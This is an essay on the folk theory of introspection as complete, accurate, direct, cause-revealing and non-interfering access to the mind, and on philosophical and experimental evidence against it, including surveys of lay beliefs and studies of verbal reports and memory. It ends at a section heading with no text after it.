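# The Folk Theory of Introspection as a God's-Eye View of the Mind, and the Evidence Against It

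## What introspection is, and what the god's-eye view claims

Introspection is learning about one's own current or very recent mental life in a way that is not available to anyone else. Someone who notices that she is bored, or that a song has been going round in her head for the last minute, is introspecting. The word comes from the Latin for "looking into", and many people picture introspection that way, as a gaze turned on the mind. The psychologist Nick Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, describes this picture as one of "an inner eye that could observe our mental life", which he thinks is false.

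The god's-eye view is the folk picture of introspection in its most generous form, in which an inner eye looks down on the mind from above and sees everything that has happened there recently. This goes much further than the claim that people can introspect at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) illustrates the difference with a comparison adapted from the philosopher Crispin Wright. A person looking into a kaleidoscope sees shapes that nobody else in the room can see, so the others do best to ask her about them. She can still miscount the symmetry, or be colour-blind without knowing it. Wright himself doubted that self-knowledge is like this, but the comparison shows that a person could have a private view of her own mind, and a better one than anybody else's, without having a god's-eye view of it.

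### What counts as introspection

Philosophers disagree about how introspection works. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept at least that it yields judgments about one's own mind only, and about what is happening there now or happened a moment ago.

Introspection must concern the mind, so "it feels as though my arms are crossed" is an introspective judgment, while "my arms are crossed" is a judgment about arms, though the two usually occur together. It must also concern only one's own mind. A person who learns from a mirror that she is angry is not introspecting, because the same method would work on her brother. Everyday speech breaks the time limit most often. People say they are introspecting when they wonder why they left a partner last month, but on the philosophers' usage they are doing something else, perhaps remembering and interpreting. A man who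 was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk cannot know that by introspection today, though he may be able to introspect that he now has a vivid memory of it.

Philosophers disagree about what introspection requires beyond this minimum. Many say it must be direct, so a person who sees a car twenty feet away and concludes "I must be having a visual experience of a car" has not introspected. Many also say it must detect something already there. A woman who calls up an image of a pink elephant as she announces that she is picturing one does not meet this condition. Her statement is true, and she knows it in a way nobody else can, but she created the state she reports. Most people would also say that introspection takes effort, and that we do it only now and again, by a special act of reflection. Philosophers who think that consciousness itself consists in the mind's constant monitoring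 of its own states reject this last condition.

The definition at the start of this section leaves out the three disputed conditions. One of them, directness, is a claim of the god's-eye view that experiments can address, so the definition should not assume it. People who inferred their own feelings from evidence that only they have, such as their inner speech and imagery, would still be introspecting in this sense, but people who relied wholly on evidence available to any bystander would not.

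### States and processes

A mental state is something a person thinks, feels, wants or intends at a given time, such as wanting soup on a wet evening. A mental process is the way a mental event or outside influence leads to another mental event. The process that led the person to want soup might have begun with the cold, a neighbour frying onions, or seeing soup at the top of the menu.

If a waiter asks a diner what he wants and he says "soup", it is hard to see how anybody could correct him. If a friend asks why, he says just as readily "because it's cold out". The second answer is true only if the cold made a difference, so that he would have been less likely to want soup on a warm evening, and it is not obvious that he could tell this from anything he notices about his present wanting. His answer may also be a correct guess, since most people would guess the same about a stranger who ordered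 soup in November. A correct guess is not enough for introspective access in the sense that the experiments need, which is the ability to report a state or process because one is aware of it.

The line between the two is not perfectly clean. Suppose the man reasoned that there were lentils in the cupboard but no bread, so he would have soup. He may well be aware of each of those thoughts, which are all states. It is a further claim that one thought led to the next, although a very plausible one in this case.

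Much of the modern argument depends on this distinction. In their 1977 attack on self-reports, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson denied that people have access to the processes behind their behaviour and attitudes. But they accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, that people can know the attitudes themselves, and their current sensations, with "near certainty". (A later book by Nisbett and Lee Ross seems to credit people with less knowledge of their attitudes.) Reading their work as proof that nobody knows his own mind therefore goes beyond what they claimed.

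### Five claims

The god's-eye view runs together at least five claims:

- It is complete. Nothing that has recently passed through the mind escapes the person's notice.
- It is accurate. The person sees thoughts and feelings as they were.
- It is direct. No inference comes between the state and the report.
- It reaches causes. The person sees why a thought or wish arose, as well as what it was.
- It leaves what it looks at unchanged.

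Dividing the god's-eye view into five claims makes it possible to weigh the evidence on each one separately. No philosopher or psychologist set out these five claims as a doctrine, and few philosophers have held them all.

Completeness and accuracy are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the terms philosophers use for strict versions of each. Self-intimation, the term for completeness, means that if a person is in a mental state, she knows that she is. Infallibility, the term for accuracy, means that if she believes by introspection that she is in a state, she is in it. The two conditionals run in opposite directions, so either can hold without the other. A woman might be right about every feeling she notices but fail to notice half of them, or she might notice every pang of jealousy she has but occasionally report one she did not have.

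Completeness is indefensible if taken literally, and no major contemporary philosopher thinks that introspection reaches the whole mind. It has no access, for instance, to the early stages of vision or to the process of picking out speech sounds. The version worth testing concerns thoughts, feelings, wishes and intentions. The standard problem case for this version is David Armstrong's long-distance truck driver, who "comes to" late at night and realises that he has been driving for some time with no awareness of what he was doing. A good deal was going on in his mind, since he was steering and braking. A defender can reply that the driver was aware of it all and immediately forgot it. This reply is hard to dismiss by reflection alone, and it makes completeness partly a question about memory.

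To challenge the claim that introspection is accurate, the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose torturers press a hot iron to his back nineteen times and then secretly use an ice cube. Churchland suggests that the spy will think he is in pain. He may be right, but one could reply that a man who expects pain that strongly does feel it for an instant, which would make his report true. Eric Schwitzgebel's example relies less on stipulation. People tend to think they see a broad, stable scene that blurs only at the edges. When they keep their eyes fixed and attend away from the centre, they find that only a small part of it is clear. If he is right, people can be wrong about a visual experience while they are having it.

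Infallibility means that error is impossible, so a single conceivable error refutes it, such as one caused by a stroke that cut the link between pains and beliefs about pain. The folk claim is only that people do in fact see their minds correctly, so refuting it requires evidence of a number of real errors under ordinary conditions.

Philosophers call directness immediacy, meaning that a belief rests on no inference or evidence. Bertrand Russell tied immediacy to accuracy because, without inference, there seems to be no step at which a mistake could enter. But if introspection is a causal process that leads from a state to a belief about that state, it can go wrong without any reasoning, as a fuel gauge can stick. The feeling of directness is also weak evidence that no inference took place. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has pointed out that strong chess players seem simply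 to see that a move is good, though they are relying on tacit theory built up over years. People have had a lifetime's practice at interpreting minds, so a fast enough inference about their own might feel like no inference at all.

The claim about causes has no standard name in philosophy, probably because so few philosophers ever made it. Discussing the evidence that people misjudge the influences on their own reasoning, the Internet Encyclopedia asks "who would have ever thought that we were infallible with respect to that?" René Descartes did not think so. In a June 1647 letter in his *Correspondence*, he told the diplomat Pierre Chanut that as a child he had loved a girl with a slight squint, and that for a long time afterwards he felt drawn to people who squinted without knowing why. He worked out the cause later by combining the memory with a theory of how impressions leave folds in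 the brain.

His story also bears on the last claim, because reflecting on the attraction and seeing that the squint was a defect ended it at once. Philosophers as different as Christopher Hill and Jesse Prinz hold that attending to an experience often intensifies it, and Hill thinks attention can even create one. The folk view could survive this in part. A toothache that sharpens under attention is still a toothache, so the report "my tooth hurts" stays true, but a report of exactly how much it hurt before one attended to it is much less reliable.

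### Descartes, Locke and Hume

Descartes nevertheless has a reputation as the father of the god's-eye view. It rests on passages such as the one in the *Meditations* where he allows that he may not be seeing or hearing anything, but insists that he seems to, and that this "cannot be false". He also defined thought as everything within us of which we are immediately conscious, which seems to make us aware of all our thoughts by definition.

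Elliot Samuel Paul (2018), in *Descartes's Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt*, argues that Descartes does not deserve this reputation, because he did not think that being conscious of a thought amounts to knowing it. Descartes writes in the *Discourse* that "many people do not know what they believe", and adds that to learn what people really thought he had to watch what they did. Elsewhere he allows that people examining their own beliefs may overrate how strong those beliefs are, particularly in matters of faith. Paul also concludes, more contentiously, that without the method of radical doubt Descartes would not grant a person certain knowledge even that a thought exists. Margaret Wilson, who knew the difficult passages well, concluded instead that Descartes was inconsistent. Either way, he did not hold that people ordinarily know all their own beliefs.

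John Locke supplied the perceptual model of introspection in his *Essay concerning Humane Understanding*. He described reflection, by which the mind notices its own operations, as so like the senses that it might be called "internal sense". But he did not think this sense revealed everything in the mind. Nobody can be wholly ignorant of what he does when he thinks, Locke thought, but without attention he has only an obscure notion of it, like a man who passes a clock every day and never examines it. Children come to reflection late because the outside world interests them so much, and some adults hardly reflect at all.

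David Hume gives the full-strength statement of completeness and accuracy in *Of the Sceptical and other systems of philosophy*, in his *Treatise*. He argued that since we know the mind's actions and sensations by consciousness, they must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". The first half is completeness and the second is accuracy. Even Hume thought that mental effort affects feelings. A few pages earlier he remarks that straining the imagination always hinders the regular flow of the passions, although he was discussing difficult reasoning, not self-observation as such.

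### The laboratory and the deadlock

In the later nineteenth century, psychologists made introspection their main laboratory method. They asked how much two stimuli must differ before the experiences differ noticeably, or how weak a stimulus can be before a person stops perceiving it, and they made solid progress on such questions. They did not trust untrained observers. Wilhelm Wundt, in Germany, reportedly gave no credit to people with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Edward Titchener, a leading figure in America, wrote a 1,600-page training manual and held that observing one's own experience is at least as hard as observation in the physical sciences. The founders of introspective psychology were therefore already some way from the folk view, on which introspection needs no training. They differed from the philosophers partly because their questions were harder. It is easier to judge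 "I am seeing red" than "this sensation is twice as intense as that one".

They also had to answer Auguste Comte's objection that a thinker cannot split himself in two and watch himself reason. Wundt replied by narrowing introspection to simple processes such as seeing red, which he thought was much the same whether or not one was introspecting. For much of the rest, he sent psychologists to study language, myth and culture. Others argued that the mind passively registers even what lies at the edge of attention, so an observer can report it without interfering. Jérôme Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, objects that this reply made the method depend on a particular theory of consciousness, as if nobody could take a temperature without first accepting one theory of heat.

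Psychologists then disagreed over whether a person can grasp a sentence or reach a judgment without any picture, sound or other sensory trace in mind. Observers in Oswald Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg reported such imageless thoughts, while Titchener, at Cornell, denied that there were any. Both camps agreed that this was a question of fact, but they had only introspection to settle it. Sackur describes the result as a standoff of "my introspection against yours".

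The deadlock does not refute the god's-eye view outright, because people may differ in how much they think in images, and each camp may have described its own minds correctly. But if the observers' minds were alike, then highly trained people on one side were wrong about whether a thought they had just had contained an image, which is about as simple as questions about mental states get. Nobody could find out which was the case, because only the person who had each thought could observe it. From the 1910s onward, behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only stimuli and outward behaviour, used disputes like this one to argue against introspection, and pure introspective psychology died out in the 1920s.

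Introspection returned to psychology as an object of study. Researchers now collect what people say about their minds as data, without taking it at face value. Sackur notes that when a report conflicts with the best model drawn from behaviour and the brain, researchers side with the model. This requires a way to find out what happened in a person's mind other than asking them, and experiments provide one for causes. For example, an experimenter can put half the diners in a cold room and half in a warm one, test whether the cold made any of them want soup, and compare the result with what the diners say.

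## How much access people think they have to their own minds

Showing that diners are wrong about why they wanted soup would contradict common sense only if people ordinarily expect to know the reasons for their desires. Psychologists have mostly assumed that they do. Nisbett and Wilson held that people believe they have "direct access" to their own cognitive processes, and felt they had to explain why we are "unaware of our unawareness". Kozuch and Nichols (2011) were the first to test the assumption systematically, in five surveys reported in *Awareness of Unawareness*.

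### Is the belief universal?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in a 2008 article that belief in a transparent mind is probably universal, and that evolution built it in. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he lists the assumptions philosophers usually start from: people know their own thoughts with far more certainty than they know anyone else's, outsiders normally cannot correct them, and they get this knowledge in a way nobody else could use. Carruthers rejects these assumptions because he thinks people interpret themselves much as they interpret others.

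On his account, people assume that if they think they are undergoing some mental event, they are, and that if they are undergoing one, they can immediately know it. These assumptions resemble the claims of accuracy and completeness, but the second is weaker than completeness because it requires only that a person *can* know, not that she always does.

One of Carruthers's arguments is that an inborn belief in a transparent mind would explain why the idea has dominated Western philosophy. But Descartes and Locke fit this history badly, as the previous section showed, and Kozuch and Nichols add Leibniz, who believed in perceptions too faint to notice and even in desires that sway people without their knowledge. They suspect that his wider theory drove him to a view he would otherwise have found odd. Carruthers also argues that working out what others are thinking would become much more complicated,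 and no more accurate, if people had to allow for others not knowing their own minds. But accuracy might improve, since someone who could tell that a friend was unknowingly angry would presumably predict the friend's behaviour better.

Carruthers thought the most direct test would come from children and from other cultures. He proposed asking whether Mary, sitting in the next room, could be deciding to go to the well for water without knowing that she is deciding this. In unpublished pilot work, Clark Barrett put the question to the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who said it was impossible. They found it quite possible that John did not know what Mary was deciding, so they were not just rejecting an odd story about Mary.

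This is suggestive, but the question goes beyond the belief Carruthers describes. Someone who thinks Mary could know her decision if she turned her mind to it should easily be able to imagine that she has not done so. The Shuar may therefore believe something stronger than he claimed. Or they may have been responding to the word "deciding", if deciding, like promising, is something a person cannot do unknowingly.

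### What American students expect

Kozuch and Nichols borrowed the format of the Mary question and removed one of its ambiguities by stipulating that the person is paying attention. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Arizona read four scenarios. In one of them John is deciding to go outside and attending closely to what he thinks and feels, yet he does not know *that* he is deciding it. Half of the students read this version. The other half read that he does not know *why* he is deciding it. All of them rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether this really could happen. These were the average ratings:

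| What the person is doing | Does not know that he is doing it | Does not know why |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the beach | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Deciding to go outside | 3.94 | 5.20 |
| Feeling happy | 4.07 | 5.24 |
| Feeling an urge | 4.53 | 5.41 |
| All four | 4.09 | 5.34 |

The students readily accepted that people can be ignorant of why they are in a state. When asked about ignorance of the state itself, their average rating was near the middle of the scale, but the ratings varied about as much as they would if they had been spread evenly over all seven answers. Some students must therefore have thought such ignorance impossible and others quite likely, unlike the agreement found among the Shuar. The students' ratings for "deciding" also did not stand out from those for "feeling happy", which counts a little against the idea that the word alone produced the Shuar's answer, at least for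 speakers of English.

The second survey asked 99 undergraduates what they can usually see in their own minds, since something can be possible without being usual. They rated two sentences on the same seven-point scale. One said that when I am making a decision, such as whether to go swimming, I can usually see what leads me to it if I pay attention to my thought processes. The other said the same about feeling an urge to go swimming. On average, the students agreed more with the sentence about decisions (5.47) than with the one about urges (4.69). A separate group of 43 students had little trouble explaining the difference between an urge and a decision, so confusion over the words is unlikely to have mattered much. But everyone in the survey rated both sentences together, which encourages people to look for a contrast.

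In the third survey, 90 undergraduates each read about one of two classic experiments and predicted whether its participants had been aware of what influenced them. In one experiment, people accepted much stronger electric shocks after researchers gave them a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and "butterflies", which are symptoms of the shocks themselves. In the other, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Most participants in both experiments had been unaware of the influence, but the students weren't told this. Half the students failed a comprehension check, which left about 45. These students expected people to be aware of blaming the pill (5.23 out of 7) but not of the effect of the word pair (3.19).

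Kozuch and Nichols took this as evidence that people expect to see the processes behind their decisions but not mere associations. However, the two questions were not quite parallel. The pill question was about whether people knew they had a certain belief, that the pill caused their symptoms, while the detergent question was about whether people knew that one thing had caused another. A student could expect the participants who took the shocks to know what they believed about the pill without expecting them to know that this belief made them take more shocks.

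The fourth survey gives a cleaner comparison. Kozuch and Nichols suspected that decisions are special because people think of them as reasoned. They had 98 people on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people fill in surveys for small payments, read about a game in which one player had $10 and could give some of it to a stranger. Half read that players gave more when a drawing of an eye happened to be at the top of the screen. The other half read the same story with a webcam in place of the eye. On a scale from 1 to 6, people tended to agree that players would know the webcam had made them more generous (3.91), and to disagree about the eye (2.71). One participant explained that when people know someone is watching, they do what others will see as right.

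This fits the hypothesis, because being watched is a reason to be generous and a drawing of an eye is not. It would also fit if people expect to be aware of any influence they notice, whether or not it gives them a reason to act. A webcam with a circle drawn round it is hard to miss, while several people said the players had probably paid no attention to the eye.

In an experiment by Benjamin Libet, activity in the part of the brain that controls movement began to build up before people were aware of deciding to flex a wrist. In their last survey, Kozuch and Nichols tested whether this timing clashes with what people expect. They described a simplified version of the experiment to some of 88 undergraduates, and to the others a similar experiment in which people drew back from a picture of a spider. In both, the brain activity came half a second before the movement. The survey question was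 whether the students themselves would have known they were about to move by the time that activity began. Kozuch and Nichols excluded 23 students who had clearly misunderstood. Among the rest, 68% of those who read about the wrist said yes, compared with 19% of those who read about the spider. With a stricter screen, the figures were 79% and 0%, but only 32 students remained.

In pilot surveys, a clear majority of those who simply heard Libet's result said it did not surprise them. Kozuch and Nichols put this down to hindsight or poor understanding, and they may be right. But people can also hold an expectation without being very attached to it.

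On this evidence, the students claimed much less access to their minds than the god's-eye view implies. They accepted that some causes are hidden from them, and many accepted that some thoughts are too. But they expected to see what leads them to a decision most of the time, which is the expectation Nisbett and Wilson attacked. The surveys do not show whether they think they know their reasons because they chose to act on them, or think they notice their thoughts and infer which one led to the decision. Only the first would be a claim to see causes directly.

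Most respondents were undergraduates at one American university, and many had probably heard of Freud. Explicit questions also let people give the answers they think the researchers want. Kozuch and Nichols reply that the differences between conditions still need explaining, whatever influence the researchers had. This reply works only if the pressure to please was the same in each condition. People's abstract opinions about introspection may also differ from how they treat their own thoughts when something important depends on them.

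### Trusting one's own introspections

The psychologist Emily Pronin argues in *The Introspection Illusion* (2009) that people give great weight to their own thoughts, feelings and intentions when they judge themselves, and little to their own behaviour. When they judge others, they do something closer to the reverse, even when they know what those people were thinking.

*Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007) reports an experiment with 64 Stanford undergraduates. Half of them, the voters, read three proposals supposedly before the California legislature, such as one to allow larger cargoes at the Port of Los Angeles, along with the position each party had supposedly taken. Students in a pilot test had thought Democrats and Republicans equally likely to support these proposals. The voters wrote down every thought as it came to them, then voted and named their own party.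 Each of the other 32 students received one voter's written thoughts, votes and party.

The voters sided with their own party on an average of 2.38 of the three proposals, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, the voters rated the influence of the party's views on them at 3.97 on average, while the observers rated it at 4.84. In making these ratings, the voters said they had considered their thoughts (5.50) more than the match between their votes and the party line (4.09). The observers said they had weighed the two about equally (5.03 and 5.06).

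Those last figures are self-reports about how people reached a judgment, the kind of evidence in dispute, so Pronin and colleagues also checked them against the thoughts the voters had written down. Voters who had written more thoughts about their party rated themselves as more influenced by it, with a correlation of 0.58. Among observers, who had read the same thoughts, the correlation was 0.06. The voters seem to have looked inward and taken the absence of thoughts about the party as a sign that it had not mattered.

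The participants may have been right about all of their own thoughts. If they made a mistake, it was to assume that they would have noticed any influence on their votes. It is hard to tell how large that mistake was, because no group voted without the party labels, and at least the cargo proposal came with each party's argument as well as its position. A Democrat convinced by the argument about jobs would have voted with the party without following it. The experiment is better evidence of how people judge influence than of who judged it correctly.

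Pronin describes a study of a different bias. Participants took a supposed test of social intelligence, were all told they had done badly, and then thought aloud about whether the test was any good. Observers rated those who were harsher about the test as more biased, but the test-takers' ratings of their own bias were not reliably related to how harsh they had been. Some observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, but this made no real difference to how biased they thought the test-taker was.

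Part of the disagreement may be over what "biased" means. Pronin and a colleague asked students what it would mean to be biased in various situations, including one in which a roulette wheel has landed on red four times in a row. The students could choose between thinking that black must be due and placing an unusually large bet on black. When the question was about "you", 68% chose the thought, but only 42% did when it was about "Linda". A voter who denies that the party influenced him may just mean that he was not thinking about the party, which is often true.

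Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people admit to bias more readily in the abstract than in any specific instance. This may be how the students in Arizona could accept that people are sometimes ignorant of their own motives and still be confident about their own decisions. A person can hold the general belief without doubting himself until he applies it to something he has just done, and then he can look inward and find nothing wrong.

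People's beliefs about introspection seem to contribute to their sense that they are less biased than others. In another of Pronin's experiments, some students read an article on how often people miss the causes of their own behaviour. Then, in what they took to be a separate study, they rated their susceptibility to various biases. They did not rate themselves as less biased than their classmates, whereas students who had read an unrelated article did.

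Pronin suspects that people in all cultures feel introspection to be immediate, but that they differ in how much authority they give it. In more collectivist cultures, she suggests, people wondering which book they will enjoy may think more about which one others expect them to enjoy. Some Eastern traditions use meditation to quiet the inner world instead of listening to it. These are conjectures, and even with the Shuar pilot study, they give little support for calling the folk view universal.

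### Three explanations of the overestimate

Carruthers proposes that people are born assuming that minds are transparent to themselves. The surveys do not refute him. A student who has learned about the unconscious could override an innate assumption, much as people learn to override the impression that the sun goes round the earth. Most of the surveys also did not test his claim, which is that people expect to know *that* they are thinking or deciding something. The surveys about urges, pills and webcams mostly asked about causes. Because his theory is not about causes, it does not explain why people overestimate their knowledge of what caused a decision, or why they expect to know more about their decisions than their urges.

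Kozuch and Nichols offer an explanation that does not need an innate belief. They draw on Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth, the sense of understanding how something works much better than one does. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. After writing these, they usually rated their understanding lower. They also answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. General overconfidence does not explain the drop, since people who described how to bake cookies or told the plot of a film did not lower their ratings afterwards.

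Rozenblit and Keil think devices mislead people because they have a few distinct, visible parts. Someone who can see the teeth of a zipper feels that he has seen how it works. Kozuch and Nichols suggest that a decision seems similar from the inside. A person finds a few distinct thoughts and wishes, which probably did play some part, and can build a plausible explanation from them. Someone who bakes cookies can see whether it worked, but a person has no clear sign that an explanation of a decision is complete, and people rarely prove such an explanation wrong. An urge or an association has fewer visible parts, so the account also fits the difference between them and decisions.

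How well the analogy holds depends on what causes the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives one possible cause as the feeling that one already knows whatever one could easily look up. If that is the main cause, the analogy fails, because there is nowhere to look up why one wanted soup. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a cause that fits the analogy better, which is that people may confuse knowing what a device is for, or how to use it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a man who knows why soup is a sensible order on a cold night might mistake this for knowing how he came to order it. That would also explain the webcam and the eye, because people would expect to notice an influence whenever it made sense to them. Kozuch and Nichols did not run the test their analogy suggests, which is to have people write out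 in detail how they reached a decision and then see whether they still feel that they know.

The previous section's comparison with practised chess players comes from *How we know our minds* (Gopnik, 1993). It explains why knowledge of one's own mind feels direct, while the illusion of explanatory depth would explain why that knowledge also seems to extend to causes. Both could well be at work.

Gopnik's evidence from children counts against the idea that people simply see their own minds. Many three-year-olds consistently misreport some of their own mental states from moments before, and they have similar trouble with other people's. At about four they improve at both. If children could see their own beliefs directly, we would expect them to report those correctly before they could do the same for other people's. But the children were reporting past states, so they may have known what they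 thought at the time and been unable to recall it a moment later.

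## What memory keeps of a thought by the time it is reported

Most adults' self-reports, like those of Gopnik's three-year-olds, come after the thoughts they describe. The man who tells a friend that he wanted soup because of the cold is describing a past thought, so what he can say depends partly on what he remembers.

### Observing a moment later

The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that a thinker cannot split himself in two to observe his own reasoning, but he made some allowance for observing emotions. He believed that the organs of passion are separate from the organs of observation, although he added that a strong passion leaves no room for calm study. With reasoning, he thought, the same organ would have to do both the reasoning and the observing. He also mocked philosophers for telling the observer to shut out every sensation and all intellectual work before contemplating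 what was going on in his mind, since nothing would then be going on there.

John Stuart Mill replied that people can attend to several things at once, though less well to each, so observing oneself is difficult but not impossible. He added that a person can study a thought through memory the moment after it happened, while the impression is fresh. Mill believed that people usually get their best knowledge of their own intellectual acts this way.

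William James quoted both men at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He thought Mill was right in practice, but he agreed with Comte that a feeling must be past before anyone can name or judge it. He applied this even to "I feel tired", which seems to report a feeling as the person has it. James argued that someone who says this is no longer simply tired but in the state of saying so, and that naming the feeling has briefly weakened it. This is hard to believe of a toothache, which usually outlasts the sentence, but easier to believe of quick or complicated states, which include James's best examples. He asked who could be sure of the exact order of feelings in rapid succession, or say whether an object feels bigger against the back or the cheek.

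If James was right, what people call looking into their minds is a kind of remembering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wundt saw two weaknesses in relying on memory this way. People who re-examine a remembered thought can find only what they retained of it, and they may add to it by association without realising. Later experiments bear on both weaknesses.

### From attention to speech

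Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, modeled what happens between having a thought and reporting it, and later expanded the model into a book. They kept the model's assumptions few so that psychologists with different theories of memory could accept it.

In this model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only perhaps four familiar items at a time. While an item is there, she can report it. She can say it directly if it is already in words, but she has to find words for an image, and she may move on before she has finished. New items soon displace the old ones, and a few seconds of a distracting task, such as repeatedly subtracting seven, can erase them. Some of what she attended to also goes into long-term memory, but storing a new combination of items takes about eight to ten seconds of processing. To report it later she must search for it,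 and the search may fail or bring back something similar from another occasion. If it fails, she can still answer by working out what she probably thought.

A person who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head might hold in mind the 7, the 45, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, and she could report any of these. When she adds 3 and 4 or recognises a face, the answer comes to her with no steps to report. More tasks become like this with practice, so an expert may be able to say less than a beginner about how she does something.

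The model therefore rejects the completeness claim even for a perfectly honest and careful reporter. It leaves much more of the accuracy claim standing, provided that the researcher asks for the right thing at the right time. Ericsson and Simon distinguish several requests that critics of introspection tend to lump together:

- In thinking aloud, a person says whatever is going through her mind as she works, without explaining it.
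- In a report just afterwards, she says what she remembers thinking. If the task was short, some of it will still be in short-term memory and will help her find the rest.
- When a researcher asks her why she did something, or how she generally does such things, the answer may never have been in her memory at all. People often pay no attention to their reasons while they act, so they have to construct them.

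The wording of a question matters as well. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solving a puzzle aimed at a particular intermediate position. If he asks "Did you aim at that?", she could say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions, unprompted, that she was first trying to reach that position, her report is much harder to explain unless she remembered it. Ericsson and Simon used this reasoning against Nisbett and Wilson, whose evidence came largely from questions about causes, often asked some time after the event.

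### Reports that match what people did

A 1978 experiment used response times to check self-reports. Participants saw two letters and decided whether they were in alphabetical order. People are slower when the letters are close together in the alphabet, the opposite of what one would expect if they counted from one letter to the other. The experimenters suspected that people often settle a doubtful pair by silently reciting part of the alphabet. After each pair, participants reported whether they had done this and how far they had gone. The more letters they reported reciting, the longer they had taken to answer.

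The reports thus agreed with a measurement that the participants did not make. Participants might have inferred from a slow response that they had recited a lot of letters, but they would have had to do this trial after trial, from quite small differences in time. The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the task was short, the thoughts were already in words, and the question came at once and did not ask for a cause. A run-through is a process, but a person can be aware of the states that make it up, which are the letters she says to herself.

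Ericsson and Simon collected other examples of agreement. In one experiment, people said aloud which rule they were following as they sorted cards into piles. An earlier version had seemed to show that people state one rule and follow another. The psychologists Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated it and traced the mismatch to lucky guesses and to pictures that were ambiguous under the rules. Their participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that the stated rules matched how people sorted, but it is weaker evidence about introspection than it seems, because stating a rule may itself commit a person to following it.

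Whether people report a thought can depend on how soon they are asked. In several experiments, people learned to pair one item with a second, and the second with a third. They then learned to pair the first with the third more quickly. When the experimenters chatted with them afterwards, none gave any sign of having used the middle item as a link, and psychologists took this as evidence of unconscious learning. Dean and Martin instead showed people each item again as soon as they had learned the last list, and asked what came to mind. Most reported using at least one linking item. Showing the items again may have suggested links that nobody had used, but the learning advantage appeared to depend on whether people reported them. After ten extra rounds of practice, people reported fewer links, as the model predicts for a skill that has become automatic.

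### Forgetting and filling in

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared thinking aloud with reporting just afterwards. The study gave 24 students four kinds of problem: unscrambling words, adding three three-digit numbers, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns. In some conditions students thought aloud as they worked. In others they worked silently and then immediately said what they had been thinking. Some of these students could see only their answer as they reported, while others could see the original problem.

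Students who could see only their answer said much less. They made an average of 4.6 statements per problem for the visual patterns, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud, and 7.6 for addition, compared with 10.1. For the sums, most of the loss was in the early steps, which fell from 3.6 statements to 0.6, while statements about the last steps fell only slightly. The students may have remembered some things they did not bother to say, but that would not easily explain why they left out the early steps so much more often. They seem to have forgotten the steps on the way to the answer within the time it takes to do a sum.

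Students who could see the original sum made 13.3 statements on average, more than they made while adding aloud. Russo and colleagues suggest that they were filling in. Anyone who can see the numbers can add them again and report those steps, whether or not she took them the first time. But the students who thought aloud may also have left out steps for lack of time, and thinking aloud made them worse at adding, so it is a poor standard for judging the other reports. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no perfect record of what the students thought. Their evidence of forgetting is therefore stronger than their evidence of fabrication.

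The studies that Ericsson and Simon review include a clearer case of filling in. Children played on a wheel of fortune, where a pattern showed whether they were about to win. One boy had learned to predict correctly, but when the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. His first answer was a good self-report, and he was mistaken only after the experimenters had made it awkward to keep saying that he did not know.

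People can forget the basis of a judgment even after trying to write it down. In another study, people learning to recognise a category of items wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted a set of new items. A week later they sorted the same items again using only what they had written, and strangers sorted them using the same descriptions. The participants' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own first attempts. They had evidently known something during the first test that they left out of the rule and no longer had a week later. Ericsson and Simon suggest that some of this knowledge may have been memories of particular examples, which the items in the first test had brought back.

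This helps explain why ideas can seem to come from nowhere. People who thought aloud while solving block puzzles sometimes had an insight that seemed quite sudden to them, but the record of what they had said always contained the steps leading up to it. People who rely on memory alone, such as scientists describing a discovery years later, have no such record to check it against.

Young children have trouble reporting thoughts that adults would report easily. The developmental psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues asked five-year-olds to think silently about questions such as which room at home their toothbrush is in. Asked straight afterwards, many of the children denied that they had been thinking at all, or did not mention the toothbrush or the bathroom. Unlike some of the younger children in Gopnik's evidence, they had no false belief to confuse them. They may have forgotten the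 thought at once, or remembered it without realizing that it counted as "thinking", a word that young children may reserve for harder efforts.

Research on mind-wandering shows that adults can also be unaware of what their minds are doing. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler and colleagues had people read a text and press a key whenever they noticed that their attention had drifted. The researchers also asked them at random moments whether they were still reading attentively, and often found that their minds had wandered but they had not pressed the key. Readers could report the stray thought when asked, so they had not forgotten it. But until then they had not noticed that they were having it, or at least that it was not about the text. This counts against completeness more directly than Armstrong's truck driver does, because a defender cannot say that the readers noticed and then forgot.

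Such thoughts are also easy to lose. Ericsson and Simon conclude that people seldom recall daydreams fully unless they report them soon afterwards or make a point of remembering them. Someone solving a puzzle can look at it and be reminded of what she tried, but a train passenger who was thinking about his sister's wedding has nothing in the carriage to remind him of it.

### Reporting a single moment

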